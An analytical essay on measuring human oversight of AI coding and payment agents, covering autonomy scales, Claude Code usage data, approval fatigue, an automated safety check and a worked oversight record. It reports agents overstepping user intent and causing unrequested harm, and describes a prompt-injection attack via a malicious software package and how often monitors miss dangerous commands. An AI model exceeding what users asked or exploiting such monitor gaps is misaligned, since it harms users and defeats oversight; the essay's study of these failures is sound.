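Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and one of their own examples shows that this can change an agent's tier. Their scoring guide gives 3 for "full transaction execution authority". But their example commerce agent, a type they say executes purchases and payments, scores only 1 for its authority to act and falls in the medium tier. A strict reading of the guide would put it in the top tier.

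### One coding agent in three settings

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a coding agent to fix the online loan application form. The agent can edit files, run commands and publish changes to the live website. The programmer could supervise it in three ways.

| Setting | Level on Feng's scale | Who can stop a bad command before it runs | What the level doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every command | Unclear, perhaps 1 or 4 | The programmer, every time | Whether she reads the commands |
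| She approves a plan, then the agent carries it out | 3 during planning, then 4 | The programmer, if the plan reveals the problem | Whether she understood the plan |
| An automated check replaces her approval | 4 or close to 5 | The checking program | How many dangerous commands the check misses |

Approval of every command is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. They describe an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, but this agent works out the fix by itself and the programmer only answers yes or no, which sounds like Level 4. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, uses another five-level scale, which ranks AI by who decides and who acts. Approval of every command is clearly Level 3 on this scale, because the AI's work takes effect only once the developer signs off. At Level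 4, it takes effect unless the developer vetoes it.

With plan approval, the programmer's role changes partway through the task. She can ask for a different approach while the agent is planning, but once she approves the plan, the agent stops only if it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs a sign-off.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request, so the level still depends on the programmer's role, not the automated check's. If the check refers doubtful commands to her, she is an approver. If it blocks them without consulting her, she is nearly an observer, though she can probably still interrupt the agent and give it new instructions.

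In all three settings, the agent can publish changes to the live website, and these might be hard to undo. If the bank let it change only a test copy, its agency would fall from Level 5 to Level 4 on Safin and Balta's scale, however closely the programmer watched it.

A lower level of autonomy doesn't guarantee better oversight. The programmer has more authority when she must approve every command, but she might approve 200 commands without reading them, whereas she might spend ten minutes on a plan and find a serious mistake. An automated check could also catch more than she does in either setting, or nothing at all, depending on how good it is, and the level of autonomy would be the same.

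### Several levels at once

Staufer and colleagues rate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at Levels 1 to 4. In planning mode it works much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval on, it can take many steps without asking. They rate ChatGPT Agent at Levels 2 to 4. Business platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze change level between design and use. An employee sets up the agent at Levels 1 to 3, and it may then run at Level 5 whenever a customer record changes.

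Giving a coding agent a range of levels is accurate but vague. SAE's driving automation scale avoids this by rating the feature in use, and a similar rule would give each mode of a coding agent its own level. Even then, the level might vary by task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, rates the autonomy of AI in 11 kinds of research and development work and warns against assuming that autonomy in a narrow subtask extends to the whole category.

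### Agents supervised by other agents

The user on Feng's scale can be another AI. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. The chatbot could direct the medical agent closely at every step, which is Level 1, without any person seeing what the agent does.

Safin and Balta handle delegation better by treating the whole system as more autonomous when a sub-agent replaces a human. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also makes delegation visible, by reserving the top level of its scale for agents that can pass authority to others.

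The TrustX framework gives a system of several agents the tier of its highest-tier agent. This stops a company from hiding a risky agent among safe ones. But two medium-risk agents could approve each other's mistakes, and the system would still be rated medium-risk. A buyer would learn more from a statement of which approvals come from a person than from the tier.

### Settings that change during a task

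The bank's programmer might approve each command for an hour and then switch on automatic approval. An autonomy certificate states the maximum level of autonomy, so it would have to cover automatic approval from the start. That is safe for certification, but the certificate wouldn't help an investigator determine which setting was on when the agent broke the website.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment covers only one point in time, and advise repeating it when an agent's abilities, tools or context change. A company is unlikely to do that each time a programmer changes a setting. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels that adjust automatically. A coding agent would earn a level for each class of task and lose it if its results got worse, for example after a model upgrade. These levels would track the agent's performance, but not whether its user had stopped checking its work.

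Users may not know their own role. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research in which people were unsure what an agent required of them, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

### Whether raters agree

An autonomy level is useful to outsiders only if different people would assign the same level to the same agent. The studies below measured agreement on related judgments using alpha and kappa, statistics that equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

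| Study | What people rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) | How much people delegated to AI, on five levels | Same level 50% of the time, never more than one level apart (kappa of 0.65) |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) | How much human involvement work tasks need | Alpha of 0.51 |
| *DelegationBench* (2026) | Whether an agent should act or hold back | Alpha of 0.54 |

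The *DelegationBench* result is a problem for Level 4 in particular. An agent at that level must know which actions need approval, but three people who judged 156 scenarios often disagreed about this.

Combining ratings into one headline level can also reduce agreement between judging panels. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of agents rather than their autonomy. When a different panel judged from a different evidence file, 84 per cent of the individual ratings that both panels gave were identical, but the headline level matched in only 11 of 22 cases.

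There is less evidence about Feng's own levels. For the AI Agent Index, a second annotator reviewed every entry, and only 37 of 1,350 had discrepancies. But agreeing with an existing answer is easier than reaching the same one independently, and Feng was one of the annotators. The discrepancy count also covers all 45 kinds of information in the index, from prices to safety tests.

### What developers disclose

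The 2025 edition of the Index, published in February 2026, appears to be the latest. It covers products as of 31 December 2025, so some have probably changed since. The researchers assigned the autonomy levels themselves from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with companies, without testing how the agents behaved.

Among the 30 agents studied, chat assistants mostly worked at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, although they could act autonomously. Some companies offered only a way to stop all of a customer's agents at once.

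Developers disclosed much less about safety. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's files.

Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and their substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents.

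## What usage data show about people supervising coding agents

Usage logs can show some of what people do in the role an agent's designers give them, such as how often they approve commands, reject plans or interrupt the agent. Much of the published data comes from Anthropic, which can follow whole sessions of Claude Code.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

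Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions' experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic thinks this is because new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In the older vocabulary, users move from being in the loop to being on it as they gain experience. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

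That is plausible, but people interrupt an agent for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, the most common reason. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped Claude because they already had enough help. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

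The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users, and they may have supervised differently from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

An interruption shows that someone was there, but the lack of one shows very little, especially in long turns. A programmer who watches the whole turn and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has left. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent ran for over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September.

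Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. As with California's disengagements, the fall could mean better software or less careful supervision. Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours better software as the explanation, though an agent can finish a task and still do damage in the process.

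### What "a human in the loop" meant in 998,481 tool calls

The February study also covered agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Anthropic can't reliably follow these agents through a whole session, so it sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A high autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

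| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Publishing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Keeping the two scores separate avoids the problem of ranking everything on one scale. But Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and had Claude judge from context, so Anthropic treats the scores as useful only for comparing actions. The trading agents seem more independent than the ones fetching medical records, but nobody can infer from a score of 7.7 what an agent is allowed to do. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades really happened, so some of the actions may have been simulated.

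The autonomy score doesn't measure supervision either. An agent that moves sodium exactly as instructed gets a low score even if no one is supervising it.

Anthropic described human involvement in binary terms, reporting that 73 per cent of tool calls "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". When Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right. But it sometimes found a human where there was none, for example because the text included a user message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, though it notes that some customers may have people review the work later, where it can't see them.

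Even if the 73 per cent figure were accurate, it would be a poor measure of attention, because a person involved "in some way" could be a programmer who reads every command or one who typed a request an hour ago. The share also fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for highly complex ones, so people were less often involved in the work that was probably hardest to check.

### Approval fatigue and the automated check

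Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* addresses what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". It reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

Most commands are harmless, so users may approve them without being fatigued. Better evidence of fatigue is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it when they can read what it proposes. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

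Claude Code asked for approval by default, but that default was a poor guide to how people used it, because many prompts never appeared. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

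Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a check by a separate AI model. It works as follows.

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. For anything else, a fast filter decides whether to block the action, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the filter blocks it, the model reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.
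4. If the answer is still no, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence what it approves. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

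In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. If a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, the check might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. The August experiment compared auto mode with the review that people actually do.

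### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands.

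The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
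| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to auto mode's check. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A company that had its programmers approve commands as a second check would gain very little, at least if they behaved like these testers.

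The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning.

Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened to a test environment. If so, showing people fewer prompts wouldn't be enough to make them good reviewers.

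The experiment's main weakness is its setting. A programmer has more reason to protect her own employer's database than a stranger's practice files, and paid testers may want to finish quickly. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care than usual. The catch rate in real work could be well above 13.6 per cent, but it would have to be more than six times that to match auto mode's result. Auto mode may also do worse outside the experiment, where dangerous commands are often less obvious.

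Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and auto mode lets the agent do more work. It says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more finished code changes. Anthropic's interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though the gap between 143 and 937 is too large to attribute to a favourable choice of statistics.

### Approved but never asked for

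Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

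The second scale is a graded measure of human authority, which an approval log doesn't provide. Suppose the bank's programmer asks Claude Code to fix the loan application form. Claude decides that some old customer records are causing the error and proposes deleting them, and she clicks "approve" without reading the command. The log would show that a human authorised the deletion. But she had only asked for a working form, so her request would score close to 0.

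Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then be slightly less common in manual sessions (0.63 per 1,000) than in auto mode sessions (0.72 per 1,000). Users also choose their own mode, and those working on live systems may prefer to approve actions themselves. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm because there was more to damage.

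The grading is also weak, because a model scoring the second scale has to judge what the user consented to, and auto mode's check got that judgment wrong most often in the earlier tests. Users in manual sessions may also have set rules that let commands through, so some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt. I put much less weight on this comparison than on the experiment, but the scale is worth keeping.

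### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used agents from several companies. The developers rated how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They reported that 64 per cent did so often for at least one type, and 21 per cent often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without close review.

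Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code is no substitute for checking actions, because reading the finished code won't reveal that an agent deleted a file or sent a password somewhere while writing it. Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

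The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers. But people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the true figures may be higher.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About 69 per cent of the data came from Claude Code and most of the rest from seven other agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and in another 45.7 per cent they responded afterwards with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most of the times people correct an agent.

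That pushback shows that people pay attention to results, but it is weaker evidence that they look for hidden dangers. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, developers kept 65 per cent of what it produced, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean better code or less scrutiny. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves, so less scrutiny seems to be at least part of the explanation.

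### Should people have to approve every action?

Anthropic argued in February that it was too early for regulators to require particular forms of human involvement. It said a rule that a human must approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users supervise by watching and stepping in. It argued that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

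The August experiment strengthens the first half of this argument. If people stop about one dangerous command in seven, a law that makes them approve every command would mostly produce oversight in name only. It could also do harm if it kept companies from using a better automated check.

There is less support for the second half, that developers who give their agents more freedom make up for it by supervising in other ways. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this in their survey by comparing how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 activities with how often they approved each type of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, more autonomy went with less scrutiny. Autonomy had no significant association with the use of other safeguards. Products don't always make it easy to watch an agent, either. Only five of the 30 agents in Staufer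 and colleagues' index offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions as they happen.

Being "in a position to intervene" is also easy to claim. The programmer could have interrupted Claude at any time, but she was at lunch and not watching it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In his example, a software package tells the agent to use a second package to download some files before running a test, and the second package secretly steals data. The command looks routine, so a check or a person could easily approve it.

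Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this kind of attack. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex's equivalent mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check at all. Nearly all the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test is weak evidence of how good the check is. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the check more directly by planting attacks in records of real coding sessions. The check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

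Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Restricting access works even when both the person and the check miss something, but an agent without access to the live website can't fix it.

A regulator could require approval only for irreversible actions. In the February data, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If a coding session followed the same pattern, this rule would produce one or two prompts in every 200 actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers' poor start suggests that these rare prompts would also need to explain what the command would do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to allow several of the riskier types of action, perhaps because they had something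 concrete to check.

### What "contribute" covers at Google DeepMind

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It depends on what Google counted as steering or contributing, though both sound like far more involvement than clicking "approve".

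凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, says that Google counted a change as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and that 11.9 per cent met that test. The other 88.1 per cent include changes where people set the direction, corrected the AI over several rounds or rewrote important parts by hand. AI was the main author of 91.3 per cent of all changes. If both figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79 per cent were written mainly by AI but still needed a human to steer or contribute.

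DeepMind's count is more informative than Google's usual description of its code because it at least has a definition and a threshold. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports the company's statement that AI generates 75 per cent of Google's new code and human developers then review it. That statement would be true however long the developers spent on their reviews. DeepMind could turn its count into a graded description by publishing the number of changes at one, two, three or more rounds.

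But the number of rounds of instruction measures how much help the AI needed, not how well anyone checked its work. A developer who gave two precise instructions and then read every line would count as leaving the AI to work alone, while one who typed "carry on" three times would count as steering it.

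## A record of authority, attention and override ability, worked through for one agent

A company can describe its oversight of an AI agent in more detail than "a human reviews its work" by recording what the reviewer is allowed to do, how closely she checks the work, and whether she can stop a mistake in time. The record below, with invented figures, is for a fictional wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches them with the wholesaler's orders and prepares the payments. An accounts clerk approves most of the larger ones.

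### What the record contains

Authority varies by action, so the record lists each action separately.

| Action | What the agent may do alone | What the clerk may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice under £500 | Pay it | Cancel it, if she spots it in the day's payment list |
| Pay an invoice of £500 to £20,000 | Prepare the payment | Approve or reject it |
| Pay a larger invoice | Prepare the payment | Reject it, though only the finance manager may approve it |
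| Change a supplier's bank details | Make the change, if the request comes from the supplier's usual email address | Nothing |
| Keep running | Continue until someone stops it | Pause it at any time |

The other two parts cover the clerk's work over the last quarter.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Caseload | 240 approval requests a day |
| Attention | Average time per request | 15 seconds |
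| Attention | Material opened | The invoice in 22% of cases, the original order in 6% |
| Attention | Seeded tests | Caught 3 of 20: 2 of 7 duplicate invoices, 1 of 6 wrong amounts, 0 of 7 changed bank details |
| Override ability | Information shown | Supplier, amount and order number, but not whether the bank details have changed |
| Override ability | Time before the action takes effect | Until 4 pm on the day of approval |
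| Override ability | Reversibility | Easy to cancel before 4 pm; afterwards the wholesaler has to ask for the money back |
| Override ability | Stop drills | Stopped all payments in 4 of 5 drills |

The wholesaler could truthfully say that a human approves every payment of £500 or more, but the clerk's screen doesn't show her when a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent is allowed to make that change without asking anyone. In a common type of fraud, a criminal takes over a supplier's email account and asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. The clerk missed the change in all seven tests of this kind, and a more careful clerk might have missed it too. Highlighting new bank details on the screen would probably help more than telling her to concentrate.

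The approval software could log most of the attention fields automatically, though the minimum logs that the EU AI Act requires would contain few of them. The company would have to run the tests and drills itself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. The wholesaler set its approval limits mainly by payment size, so nobody reviews a change to a supplier's bank details, even though such a change could divert every later payment to that supplier.

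### Four conditions for effective oversight

The fields draw on four conditions set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) and later adopted by the EU's privacy watchdog. Sterz and her co-authors, who work in computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets all four conditions.

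- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The record covers this under authority and override ability.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would prevent it. This depends on what the screen shows and what she opens.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone exhausted lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Caseload and the seeded tests give some indication of it.
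- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The drills are meant to find these. In the wholesaler's fifth drill, the agent stopped, but the payments it had already sent to the bank still went out.

None of the fields covers the clerk's intentions. The company can't measure those, but it can record what it rewards her for. If her annual review counts late payments and ignores fraudulent ones, that should go in the record too, because similar targets discouraged Australia's Robodebt staff from reviewing debt notices properly.

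According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A clerk who could not see that the bank details had changed would therefore not be responsible for the lost money, even though she clicked "approve". A record of what her screen showed could protect her from unfair blame.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. When people call an overseer "effective" without qualification, they mean effective enough for the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. A regulator could use a graded record and still set a pass mark.

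### Why a 97 per cent approval rate reveals so little

The simplest figure for the wholesaler to publish would be the share of requests that the clerk approves. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless requests she rejects, and *h* her catch rate. Her approvals consist of the harmless requests she doesn't reject and the dangerous ones she misses:

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*)

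Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and she rejects 3 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because an order number is missing. We can set the catch rate at 13.6 per cent, the result for human testers in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, or at 89 per cent, the result for the automated check.

| | Catch rate of 13.6% | Catch rate of 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved, as a share of all requests | 96.903% | 96.903% |
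| Dangerous requests approved, as a share of all requests | 0.086% | 0.011% |
| Approval rate | 96.99% | 96.91% |

In 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, the weaker reviewer would stop about 14 dangerous ones and the better reviewer 89. Yet their total approvals would differ by only about 75, roughly the same difference as if one of them rejected 3.08 per cent of harmless requests instead of 3 per cent. Collecting more approvals wouldn't help tell them apart, because nobody knows either reviewer's *f* that precisely.

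In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This works when errors are common. If the agent got 20 per cent of invoices wrong and the clerk rejected only 3 per cent, she would be missing most of the mistakes. But when only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, almost everything she rejects is harmless, so her override rate mostly measures how strict she is about paperwork.

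### Designing the seeded tests

Seeded tests measure *h* directly, and 20 are enough to tell very bad oversight from good oversight. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would catch about 3 of the 20, and one with a rate of 89 per cent about 18. If the pass mark were 10, the first reviewer would pass by luck less than once in 9,000 attempts.

It isn't enough to measure a catch rate precisely. A clerk who catches 3 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. The usual formula for the number of tests needed, with 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error *d*, is

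*n* = 1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*) / *d*²

With *h* at 0.136 and *d* at 0.05, this comes to about 180 tests. At 20 a quarter, one clerk would need more than two years to complete them. Nine clerks could complete them in a quarter, but the result would be their average and could hide a clerk who catches nothing.

The wholesaler could run all 180 tests on one clerk in a quarter, but the clerk would then see about three a day. She might become more alert than she is in normal work, where dangerous requests are rare, and the tests would then overstate her catch rate.

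A reasonable procedure would look like this.

1. Someone outside the accounts team chooses the errors, based on the agent's past mistakes and on known frauds.
2. The errors appear in the clerk's normal queue at unpredictable times. The payment system blocks the money whatever she clicks.
3. The test counts as a catch only if she rejects the payment or refers it to someone for the right reason. Rejecting a fake invoice because of a missing postcode doesn't count.
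4. She learns the result immediately, as airport X-ray screeners do.
5. The company reports the share of harmless payments she rejects next to her catch rate, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

Official guidance already contains versions of this idea. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers manageable caseloads. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends planting known bad outputs among those reviewers approve.

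Planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring this, originally for pairs of AI models that write and check software. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the checker and the agent fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail on the same cases.

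Suppose half of the wholesaler's invoices are clear and half are blurry scans. The agent makes mistakes only on the scans, while the clerk misses 20 per cent of errors in clear invoices and 80 per cent in scans. If the company plants test errors evenly across both kinds, she will miss 50 per cent of them. But she misses 80 per cent of the agent's real mistakes, so the ratio of the real miss rate to the test rate is 1.6. Planting errors mainly in scans would give a more accurate estimate of how many real mistakes she misses.

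Errors that never reach a reviewer also matter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI developers' supervision of their own agents, recommends measuring detection from end to end, including gaps in automated monitoring as well as mistakes by monitors and people. It reports that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At the wholesaler, payments under £500 go through without the clerk's approval, so a criminal who knew the limit could send invoices for £490. If half of all dangerous payments fell below the limit and she caught 15 per cent of the rest, she would stop only 7.5 per cent of the total.

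### Why the three parts shouldn't become one score

A buyer comparing several companies might prefer a single grade, but an average can hide a reviewer's inability to stop a payment. Suppose an assessor marks authority, attention and override ability out of 10. One company's reviewer has full authority and studies every payment carefully, but the money leaves before she can act. The company scores 10, 9 and 0, for an average of 6.3. A second company scores 6 on all three and so gets a lower grade than the first.

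Averaging the marks is a mistake because Sterz and colleagues' conditions are all necessary, so a high mark for one can't make up for the absence of another. Using the lowest mark would avoid this mistake, but the assessor would have to decide whether a 4 for attention is as bad as a 4 for authority.

An overall catch rate, like the 7.5 per cent above, is a better summary because it has a definite meaning. But the wholesaler couldn't tell from that rate whether to lower the £500 limit, change the screen or give the clerk more time, so it should publish the parts as well.

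### What public algorithm registers contain

Britain and the Netherlands already publish descriptions of algorithms that their public bodies use, including how people review the results. Britain's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), has separate fields for how the tool fits into a decision, what information it gives staff, human decisions and review, scale of use, training, and appeals. It suggests about 150 words for this part of the record. An update in May 2025 refined the prompts for each field, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

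The Dutch interior ministry's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (MinBZK, 2024) has one free-text field for human intervention, in which organisations describe in up to 2,500 characters how people use, check and adjust an algorithm's results. According to the consultation version of November 2024, the law doesn't yet require any of the fields. But the public website shows this one even when an organisation leaves it blank, so readers can see the omission.

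| | British register | Dutch register |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | How staff make and review decisions | How staff can adjust results |
| Attention | Scale of use, but no field for time per case or catch rate | How staff check results, in their own words |
| Override ability | Information given to staff, training and appeals | Whatever the organisation includes in the same field |

The British guidance includes a fictional example in which software recommends about 3,000 school places a year, officers "sense check" the recommendations and can override them, and a director approves the result. This describes authority fairly well. The example also mentions that the council counts overrides and successful appeals, but it gives neither the counts nor the time a sense check takes.

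Real entries can give just as little detail. Computer Weekly quotes the British benefits department's description of a tool that matches claimants to medical profiles, after which an "agent" (a human member of staff) "performs a case review". In its own risk assessment, the department acknowledges that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

Britain had published 125 records by early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,421 descriptions in April. These registers show that an algorithm exists but are less useful for judging oversight. Murray (2026), a British minister, was asked in a parliamentary question, among other things, what level of human oversight applies to AI-assisted decisions. His reply, *Government Departments*, described the guidance available to departments but gave no level.

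Caseload, average time per case and the latest seeded test results would add only a few lines to either register. Some details should stay private, though, because publishing the wholesaler's £500 limit, for example, would help criminals. The British guidance allows organisations to withhold information that would let people game a system. An auditor could see the full record while the public saw a summary.

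### Gaming the measures

People who know how their employer measures them tend to raise their scores, whether or not they do the job better. Average time and material opened are both easy to fake, because a clerk can open every file without reading it.

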